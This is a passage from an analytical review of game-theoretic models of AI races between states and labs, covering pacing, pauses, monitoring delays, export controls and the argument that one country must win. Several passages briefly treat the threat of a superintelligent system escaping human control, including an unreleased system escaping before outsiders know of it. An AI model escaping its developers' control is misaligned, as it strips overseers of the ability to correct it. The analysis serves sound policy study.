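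They derive three dangers from these assumptions, the first of which is war. A state about to fall permanently under a rival's power would have reason to attack the rival's data centres first. It might steal the technology instead, as Soviet spies did from the Manhattan Project, but then the leading state would lose its advantage. In one war game they cite, states that had fallen behind regularly started a military conflict. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely once a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. If so, the danger of war may become obvious too late to stop states from entering the race.

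Loss of control is the second danger. A lead big enough to defeat every other army would probably require extremely fast progress, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. A more powerful system would also do more harm if it escaped. Yet a state can accept all this and still build. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it builds, because building carries the smaller risk.

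The third danger is that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could seize power in their own country. An American victory in the race might then destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. This should worry American voters, but it is less likely to deter a one-party state. It may also fail to deter the officials who decide whether to race, because they may expect to be among those few people.

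Katzke and Futerman conclude that if any of these dangers has a "non-negligible probability", both states would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. This is the weakest step in their argument, because it holds only if the dangers are large compared with the gain from winning, and the paper doesn't show that they are. In the worked example, a 10 percent chance of disaster is far from negligible, but each player would still rather race alone than have both hold back.

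Their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" has a similar problem, because how good verification must be depends on the real payoffs. In their payoff table, joint restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a shared race 1 and holding back alone 0. A state with those payoffs should hold back if there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. But in their example of the United States and China, the United States should hold back only if it is more than 90 percent sure that China won't build.

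Katzke and Futerman expect checks to be feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The point about data centres is stronger. Companies now use the same general models to automate their own research and to serve customers, so it would be hard to limit one use without limiting the other. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or train with far fewer chips.

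The title of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) suggests the opposite view. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Both tend to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, both may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The worked example changes in the same way, so the dispute is mostly about the size of the risk and the prize. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

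### A model of a moratorium

The games so far treat the two sides as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a leader and a laggard would each choose to pause work on superintelligence. Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the two states;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
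- the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win;
- uncertainty, which makes the gap a less reliable guide to who will win.

A state that races gains speed but has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins. A state that pauses takes full precautions. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows the outcomes when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1).

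| | Cost of losing control, level rivals | Cost of losing control, leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

The leader and the laggard have different incentives because racing helps the laggard much more. With a lead of 0.2, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause. It could raise that to 97 percent by racing alone, but that is a small gain for a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The laggard could raise its chance from 12 to 38 percent by racing alone.

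If losing control has a payoff of −2, the laggard expects 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2) = 0.21 from racing alone and 0.12 from pausing, so it races. If the payoff is −5, it expects 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5) = 0.04 from racing alone, so it pauses.

A lead can therefore make it easier or harder for rivals to pause. At a cost of 3, level rivals could both pause if they trusted each other, but with a lead of 0.2 the laggard would race even if the leader paused. At a cost of 5, level rivals would still need trust to pause, but with the same lead the laggard would pause if the leader did. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a larger lead never made the race more dangerous.

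Less extreme assumptions make a pause easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds for evenly matched rivals drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one state always builds it, so the variable measures luck. Luck has a similar calming effect in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

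This also means that if both states pause in the model, one of them still wins in the end, with no risk of disaster. A real ban that left nobody with superintelligence would probably be better for the laggard and worse for the leader than the model implies.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would bring a stable pause closer. They cite open letters, American polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is weak evidence that governments are willing to pause, because none of it required a state to give up its position in the race. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump has since proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report.

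### When defence looks like attack

The states in these models know each other's payoffs, but real governments have to infer them from behaviour, and a frightened state may behave much like an ambitious one. One result is the security dilemma, Scharre's preferred name for AI competition, in which one state's defences alarm another. Jervis illustrates it with Britain before the First World War, which needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain believed it could only be meant for attack.

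He describes two failures of empathy that make this worse. Leaders don't see that their own weapons frighten others, or that others may be arming out of fear. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggression. He said any nation that felt threatened by it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth", which implied that any Soviet objection was proof of guilt.

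Talk about AI can have the same effect. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's proposal that democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He presented it as a way to protect democracy, but a Chinese planner could reasonably read it as a plan to make China permanently weak.

According to Jervis, the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI's defensive and offensive uses are hard to tell apart, since a system that finds weaknesses in software can help to repair or exploit them. Whether AI will make attacking easier than defending is unsettled. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite fear that it will help attackers find nuclear submarines or invent biological weapons, while Fearon expects defenders to cope.

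A mistaken belief can be enough to cause a war. In 1914 both sides thought whoever attacked first would gain a huge advantage, and they learned otherwise only when trenches and machine guns stopped their armies.

A state that can survive being cheated has less to fear from trusting its rival. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could cope even if the Soviets got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the supporters' view of AGI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his warning that a country a few months behind could be "permanently left behind". If he is right, a state would find it hard to accept even a small chance that its rival will cheat.

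### When the two sides see different games

Two states may both prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, as in a stag hunt, while each thinks the other would race regardless, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Both then race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that its belief was right. Inspections can correct this misunderstanding. Dividing an agreement into small steps also helps, since neither side loses much if the other cheats on one.

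Sometimes nobody considers restraint. Jervis cites a British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It didn't mention the possibility that neither would.

Inspections are not enough if the two sides really disagree about the danger. Suppose the payoffs are those in the worked example, and state A puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent while state B puts it at 20 percent. A will race whatever B does. B knows this and races too, because it expects 0 from a shared race and −3.2 from holding back alone. Inspections would only confirm that A was racing.

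Yet A also prefers joint restraint to a shared race, by 6 to 2.5, and it gains only 1 by cheating on a deal. A would keep to the deal if cheating carried a penalty slightly greater than 1, or if evidence raised its estimate of the risk from 10 to 14 percent.

The opposite mistake is to treat a determined rival as a frightened one. Jervis thinks Britain did this in the 1930s. British leaders assumed that Hitler had limited grievances they could satisfy, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security.

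If one side thinks the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the other thinks it is chicken, the side that sees chicken is more worried and loses. Suppose A thinks the risk is 10 percent however many states race, while B thinks a second racer would raise it to 40 percent. A races, and B gives way because it expects a payoff of −1.1 if it holds back and −5 if it races too. A government in B's position therefore has a reason to hide its fears, and a government in A's position has a reason to play down the danger even if it comes to share those fears.

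## When rivals slow down without an agreement

In the games above, each side has to guess what the other will do. Real developers choose again with every model, so one can slow down for a few months, watch whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Both have a reason to want this to work, because a disaster could ruin both companies even if only one was careless.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is hard. Their second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), examines when firms that care only about profit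 would slow to a safe pace without a government making them do so.

### When pacing is stable

In the second paper's model, two firms each choose how fast to develop their AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any moment. Safety research raises a capability threshold at a steady speed g, which is slower than full speed. While the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Above it, disaster can strike, and the hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time) can grow with the distance from the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α if it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β if its rival does.

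The model compares racing, in which firms always advance at full speed, with pacing, in which they keep capability in step with safety. Under pacing, both firms advance at speed g when they are level and at the threshold. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader slows down to let it catch up if doing so benefits the leader.

Since the hazard can rise during a race, the paper summarises it as an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same to a firm. In one example, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The paper doesn't fix the unit of time. If the unit is ten years, a firm at full speed raises its own profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and an effective hazard of 0.5 means 5 percent a year. The table shows which behaviour is stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing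 only its own strategy.

| Effective hazard | Per year | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 5% | Stable | Not stable |
| 0.5 to 1 | 5% to 10% | Stable | Stable |
| Above 1 | Above 10% | Not stable | Stable |

The lower threshold is (1 − g)(α − β). If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 20 − 10 = 10 percent a year, and if both go at half speed, it grows by 5 percent. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, which is worth the risk to both firms if the effective hazard is less than 5 percent a year.

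The upper threshold is (1 − g)α, the growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone. A leader that slows to half speed loses 10 points of its own 20 percent growth, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. In return, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, which is worth the lost growth only if the hazard is above 10 percent a year.

Whenever both firms in this table would be better off pacing, pacing is stable, because a firm that breaks away can't build a lead before its rival notices and follows at full speed. None of these cases is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Between 5 and 10 percent, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Below 5 percent, both prefer to race, so a deal would help neither of them, though it might still help everyone else.

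Racing and pacing are both stable over a range of width (1 − g)β, so the range grows with the harm that each firm's progress does to the other. If β were 1.8 instead of 1, the lower threshold would fall to 1 percent a year and the upper one would stay at 10 percent. Two firms that mostly take each other's customers gain little by racing together, so both would rather pace even when the risk is small, but each still has to race if the other does.

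Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9, or 9 percent a year. One firm is at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1, which is a year's work at full speed. It considers slowing down for two years, until its rival catches up. The payoffs below are relative to the firm's initial rate of profit, and the first follows from the paper's formulas.

| What happens | Leader's payoff |
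|---|---|
| Leader slows, and its rival paces too after catching up | 0.3699 |
| Both race throughout | 0.3448 |
| Leader slows, but its rival keeps racing and the leader then resumes | 0.3396 |

A leader that is certain its rival will keep racing therefore races too. But a leader that slows down loses only 1.5 percent if the rival doesn't respond, and gains 7 percent if the rival does. On these figures, slowing down is worth trying if the rival is at least 17 percent likely to join in. This requires much less trust than the one-off stag hunt did, because the leader can go back to racing after two years.

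The firms also have to pause early enough. Suppose the hazard is a constant 9 percent a year whenever capability is above the threshold. By the paper's formulas, two evenly matched firms would pause to let safety catch up if catching up took less than about fifteen months. If it took longer, both would rather keep racing, because their existing systems would stay dangerous during the pause while their profits stopped growing. If the firms started at the threshold, safety would be too far behind for them to choose a pause after about fifteen months of racing.

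Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because the safe speed is closer to full speed and a firm gives up less by keeping to it. At g = 0.9, the two thresholds fall to 1 and 2 percent a year. More patient firms are more willing to pace when the hazard rises during a race, since they care more about the later, more dangerous years.

### Progress that a rival can't see

In the analysis so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. To allow for unreleased models, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival knows nothing about it. A firm that races in secret for a year gains half a year's lead over a rival that paces at half speed. It keeps that lead because, even after finding out, the rival can't go faster than full speed.

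The table gives the longest delay at which pacing remains stable, calculated from the paper's formulas and the numbers above, assuming a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Delay does the most harm when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing, because a small secret gain is then enough to tempt them to race. The long delays at higher hazards depend on the ten-year unit of time, so they are less reassuring than they look. If growth, discounting and danger were all ten times as fast, a delay of 11 months would become about one month.

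In this version of the model, an AI system earns money and causes danger only after its release. That leaves out companies that use an unreleased system to speed up their own research, which might be how a secret lead grows fastest. It also leaves out the possibility that such a system escapes human control before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from revealing internal progress early, for instance by letting the evaluation group METR follow their research from inside.

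Delay matters even more if stopping is final. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where a further step would add proportionally less to a firm's profits than to the risk of losing them all. A firm that stops at that point can count on its rival to follow, because the rival has no reason to go on alone. But if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind. Never stopping then becomes a stable outcome, and it is certain to end in disaster eventually.

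Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever the risk. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, stopping immediately and never stopping are both stable, and a modest improvement in monitoring can make things worse because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each waits for the other to go first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping immediately becomes stable again.

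### Two kinds of information about a rival

Restraint is harder when rivals hide their progress, but in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of a one-off race, openness about capabilities can raise the danger when a small lead is very decisive. Both results can be right because they involve different information, and the players can do different things with it.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state learns where its rival stands, then sets a level of safety that it can't change afterwards. It can therefore use the information only to judge how big a gamble it needs to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns what its rival is doing and can respond, so a rival that expects this response has less to gain from speeding up. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role when states can make their behaviour depend on each other's.

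One of the historical cases shows how secrecy can appear to keep the peace. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had several by 1990. No rival started a programme in response, because none knew how far behind it was. The secrecy prevented a race, but only because other countries did not react to a real advance. In the model of pacing, that lack of reaction is what makes a secret advance tempting.

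Disclosure often reveals both whether a company has slowed down and how close it is to the front, as when an inspector reports that it has finished training a new model. Such a report is likely to be useful when rivals still have time to respond, but more dangerous near the end of a close race, when they may have time for only one more choice. For most of a long race, repeated-game models seem the better guide, since developers have released many generations of AI systems and watched each other throughout.

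The time to respond may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a pause during which both countries keep adding computing power. The gap between them stays the same, but either country could cover that distance faster if it secretly resumed development. Gan assumes in his own model that a lab's research capacity doubles every year. At that rate, an advance that would take six months at the start of a pause would take just over three months a year later. Monitoring that was fast enough at first could become too slow, even if its speed stayed the same.

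### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), first posted in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Firms in its model, like those in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, may race at an expected loss because a disaster would hit them even if they held back. Tan argues that making the disaster bigger does not slow such a race if it would hit every competitor equally. He calls the conditions in which firms deploy AI at an expected loss the "suicide region".

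Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that deploys it first and nothing to its rival. Deployment costs 20. It has an 80 percent chance of being safe and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each firm loses 1,000.

- If a firm deploys first, it expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 20 = −140.
- If it lets its rival deploy first, it expects −0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

The firm therefore deploys. The expected loss from disaster, 200, appears in both sums and cancels out, leaving only the expected prize of 80 and the cost of 20. A firm will rush to deploy for any prize above 25, although deployment is worth its risk only for a prize above 275. If the loss from disaster were 2,000, deployment would be worth its risk only above 525, but the firm would still rush for any prize above 25, so the suicide region would be twice as wide.

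The argument depends on what the rival does if the firm waits. In the calculation, the rival deploys immediately and with the same chance of disaster. If the rival also waited, both firms would get 0, which is far better than −140. Tan acknowledges this assumption. His model starts when the race is already under way, with the rival's acceleration "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". It therefore excludes the possibility that the rival slows down in response, which pacing depends on.

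The cancellation also fails if waiting would lead the rival to deploy somewhat later. In Tan's model, the chance of a safe deployment rises with the time spent on safety research. If the rival deployed when that chance had reached 90 percent, the firm would expect −100 from waiting, which is better than −140. Any chance above 86 percent would make waiting the better choice. His result therefore applies best to the last moments of a race, when a firm believes that its rival is about to deploy regardless.

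The two models also predict different effects from a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger of a worse one. Tan expects such a warning to change little, because the winner would still take everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a warning that raised both firms' estimate of the hazard from 4 to 9 percent a year would make pacing possible, though not certain. An estimate above 10 percent would make racing unstable.

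Tan's analysis of mistrust is harder to dismiss. Suppose a firm thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe but gives its rival's only 70 percent. Its expected loss is then 300 if it lets the rival go first and 220 if it deploys first, even if the prize is worth nothing. The firm would rush just to keep its rival from deploying first, and a bigger potential disaster would give it more reason to rush. If each firm thinks its own AI is safer, both rush. Tan points out that Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each justified taking part in the race in roughly this way.

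Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make firms post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, which Tan admits nobody could pay if the disaster were global. The second is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of it for the firms to be as careful as a planner who counted both firms' losses.

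### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Gan distinguishes two reasons why AI labs go faster than they would jointly choose to. First, they are competing to become the market leader, and a lab that arrives early is more likely to succeed. Second, each lab counts only its own share of the harm, which is a third when there are three labs.

In his main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three labs together, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

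Ending the contest while each lab still ignored two thirds of the danger would cut the chance of catastrophe to 12 percent. That is a drop of 63 points, or 91 percent of the 69-point drop under the common rule. But if each lab first counted all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33 percent, and ending the contest would then account for only 39 percent of the total drop. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to the danger, to every advantage of speed, including the prize.

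Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent, and ignoring the danger to others becomes the larger cause. Gan tuned the strength of the contest to match the labs' assumed speed, so these figures are weak evidence of the contest's exact share. They are better evidence that addressing only one of the two causes could still achieve a lot.

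In this model, one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. But each lab chooses one share and keeps it for the whole period, so the rivals can't first see the lab slow down and then join it. The result describes restraint that nobody can reciprocate, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a leader might do well to slow down and wait for a response.

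### Waiting to learn

Waiting can be worthwhile both because a rival may show restraint and because a developer may learn how to make its technology safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge at random intervals. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. Both states consider a disaster worse than losing.

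They find that a race can be more dangerous when one state is behind than when the two are level. If the state that is behind badly wants to avoid losing and its technology is good enough to have a real chance, it may gamble on deploying early. It would be more careful after catching up, because it could then achieve the same performance at less risk. A state that is very far behind gives up instead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, rivals take the greatest risks when they are level, but nobody in that model can wait and learn.

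This finding also exposes a weakness in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. In the model, a follower can race to catch up without adding danger, because only the most capable firm's technology affects the risk. If a follower's hasty deployment could also cause a disaster, a leader that slowed down would encourage a dangerous race to catch up.

Safety improvements can backfire too. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the two states have fairly low enmity and one is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states always use it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind waits until it catches up before using it. Above 20 percent, the leader waits as well, and both choose the weaker version if they draw level. Reducing the chance of disaster from 21 to 16 percent can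 therefore raise the overall risk, because the states stop holding back. Further improvements reduce it.

These examples assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available. Stafford and colleagues found that the choice of equilibrium mattered most in intermediate cases, where each state holds back only if it expects the other to. The same problem of trust arises between 5 and 10 percent in the model of pacing.

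A leader could also give its rival an incentive to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard stays out of one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement if each side would lose more than it gained by breaking it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, since it offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons.

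### What the models leave out

In the model of pacing, both firms know the hazard exactly. If it is 9 percent a year but one firm believes it is 4 percent, both race, like the two states above that disagreed about the danger. Better monitoring doesn't help, and experience doesn't either if the first disaster leaves no chance to slow down afterward.

Most of these models have only two players. Fudenberg and Koh note that with perfect monitoring and rational firms, the argument that everyone stops in time works for any number of firms. But trust is harder with more rivals. If a firm is 95 percent sure that each of nine rivals will slow down, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 63 percent sure that all nine will. Even one rival that doesn't may be enough to cause a disaster, because the danger depends on the most capable system, whoever owns it.

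The model of pacing also assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. But some safety problems may become visible only in more capable systems, so pausing capabilities work could slow safety research too. In the example with a constant 9 percent hazard, level firms would pause for ten months to let safety catch up. If the pause halved the speed of safety research, catching up would take twenty months, and the firms would race instead.

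More capable AI systems may do much of the safety research themselves. If so, firms would have a reason to develop quickly until their systems were good enough to help, and then slow down. A firm following this plan would look just like one that never intended to slow down, at least until it reached that point.

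## The argument that a country must win the race

Pacing appeals to developers who fear a disaster more than they fear losing, but many American politicians and technologists fear losing more. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen urged companies and governments to drive Western AI "to absolute global dominance" and summarized his policy as "We win, they lose" (Fortune, *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic*, 2023). When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way". He also thought winning would help address the risks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

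Aschenbrenner gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any army and let a dictator rule permanently. He thinks a treaty would fail because a state that cheated could win within months, and that there would be time for safety only if democracies had a comfortable lead.

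Amodei accepts part of this. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, recalls that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he had changed his mind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower progress, but in a way that keeps the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Jack Clark (2025), another founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that winning was "necessary but not sufficient".

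The argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whatever the United States does.
2. The first to build it will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. A rival's victory would be much worse than one's own.
4. The winner will be able to control what it builds.
5. Slowing down would forfeit the lead.

### Whether China would build it anyway

The first premise holds only if a rival is likely to build such a system soon, even without an American project to chase. In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected China to start racing once AI began to automate software engineering, though he allowed that Beijing might regulate AI harshly instead. AI now writes a great deal of software, and China still has no visible state project to build superintelligence.

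Chinese officials describe the contest as an American attempt to hold their country back. The commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Asia Times quotes Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, as saying in June that China's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model" but lay in its factories and their many uses for AI. China would earn its say over AI's rules by keeping to a path suited to its own circumstances, according to a July commentary in the state-run Global Times that Asia Times also reports.

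Statements like these are partly for show. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, made a more revealing one in September, when he argued that AI threatens the party's rule and called for tighter control. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, cites this as evidence that Beijing is not racing recklessly. It may be evidence of that, but a party that fears a technology might also want to master it first.

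### Decisive strategic advantage

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead in AI: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long? The most demanding answer is a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the leader dominate all rivals. To gain one, the leader would have to turn better AI into military or economic power before its rivals caught up, and overcome their nuclear weapons.

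Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991. A coalition whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten years of progress a year, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. The seven months by which American models have led on average would equal about six years of progress, a serious advantage but well short of his example. He thinks a lead of months could still be decisive if AI improved fast enough that the leader could, for instance, disable an enemy's forces by hacking.

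Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and robot factories to turn out thousands of interceptors. In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon replies that no state could test such an attack before staking its survival on it. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random, take its systems off networks or find another way to deliver a bomb. A few surviving weapons could destroy the attacker's cities, so the attacker would need to be almost certain of success. Fearon's argument seems stronger for the next few years. Beyond that, both are guessing about technology nobody has seen.

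The argument also requires a lead to last. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI would help to build better AI. *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (Murrell, 2025) quotes the passage and notes how much the claim depends on his word "might". But followers can narrow the gap by distilling stronger models, adopting published methods and finding cheaper ones. Chinese developers, for example, use designs that run only the relevant parts of a model for each query.

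To see how these forces interact, suppose the leader's AI speeds up its research to two or three times today's pace. The follower's own research continues at today's pace, but it also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by copying the leader.

| Leader's progress per month | Share of gap closed by copying each month | Eventual gap, in months of progress at today's pace | Follower's eventual lag by the calendar |
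|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months' worth | 20% | 10 | 3.3 months |
| 3 months' worth | 5% | 40 | 13.3 months |
| 2 months' worth | 20% | 5 | 2.5 months |
| 2 months' worth | 5% | 20 | 10 months |

In every row the follower ends up moving as fast as the leader, because a wider gap leaves more to copy. Recursive self-improvement changes this only if the leader's pace keeps rising. The gap in capability then grows without limit, but a follower that closes 20 percent of it each month still ends up less than five months behind. The value of that lead depends on whether the leader could do anything decisive in those five months. The leader can also make copying harder by keeping its best models to itself, since followers can't distil a model they can't query.

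### Chips, distillation and the American lead

The United States tries to preserve its lead mainly by restricting chips. It has restricted chipmaking equipment since 2019 and has barred sales of the most advanced Nvidia processors to China since 2022. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, argues that stricter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a projection that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Tarun Chhabra (2025), also of Anthropic, told the Senate that computing power was the only critical resource in which China meaningfully lagged.

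According to Anthropic, leading Chinese labs also name the chip shortage as a chief constraint on better models, and an executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of American supply "huge, really huge". Anthropic competes with these companies, as the Tsinghua researcher Xiao Qian pointed out in the Global Times, so it may exaggerate, and so may an executive who wants imports. Still, the export controls so far appear to have worked better than Aschenbrenner predicted. He had expected China to get by with the less advanced chips it could make itself.

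Washington has not applied its chip export controls consistently. In 2025 the Commerce Department blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then persuaded Trump to lift the ban by arguing that America gains if China depends on American designs (Phenomenal World, 2025). Hyams takes the renewed sales as a sign that officials don't believe their own talk of an existential race, but they could instead have accepted Huang's argument.

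Chinese companies have found ways around the controls as well. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres. Export law allowed this because it covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. No models trained under the rule have appeared yet, so its effect is unknown.

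The other dispute is about distillation. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones. The practice is well documented, but it is unclear how much it has contributed to Chinese progress. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that China had one company near the frontier and that its future there depended on chips. Several more Chinese companies have since come near the frontier. Either chips matter less than he thought, or Chinese developers got enough of them, and enough help from American models,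 to keep up.

### Whether slowing down forfeits the lead

The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, states the fifth premise. Hyams replies that companies which distil American models advance mainly at the American pace, so "If we slow down, they are likely to slow down." *America First* makes a similar argument about open models from the rest of the world, but presents it as speculation.

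The calculation above supports a modest version of this reply. If copying closes 20 percent of the gap each month and the leader slows from three months' worth of progress per month to two, its lead shrinks from ten months' worth to five. Some lead remains because the follower slows down too. The lead would vanish if the leader slowed to the pace the follower could keep without copying. A follower that could make two and a half months' worth of progress per month without copying would overtake a leader that slowed to two.

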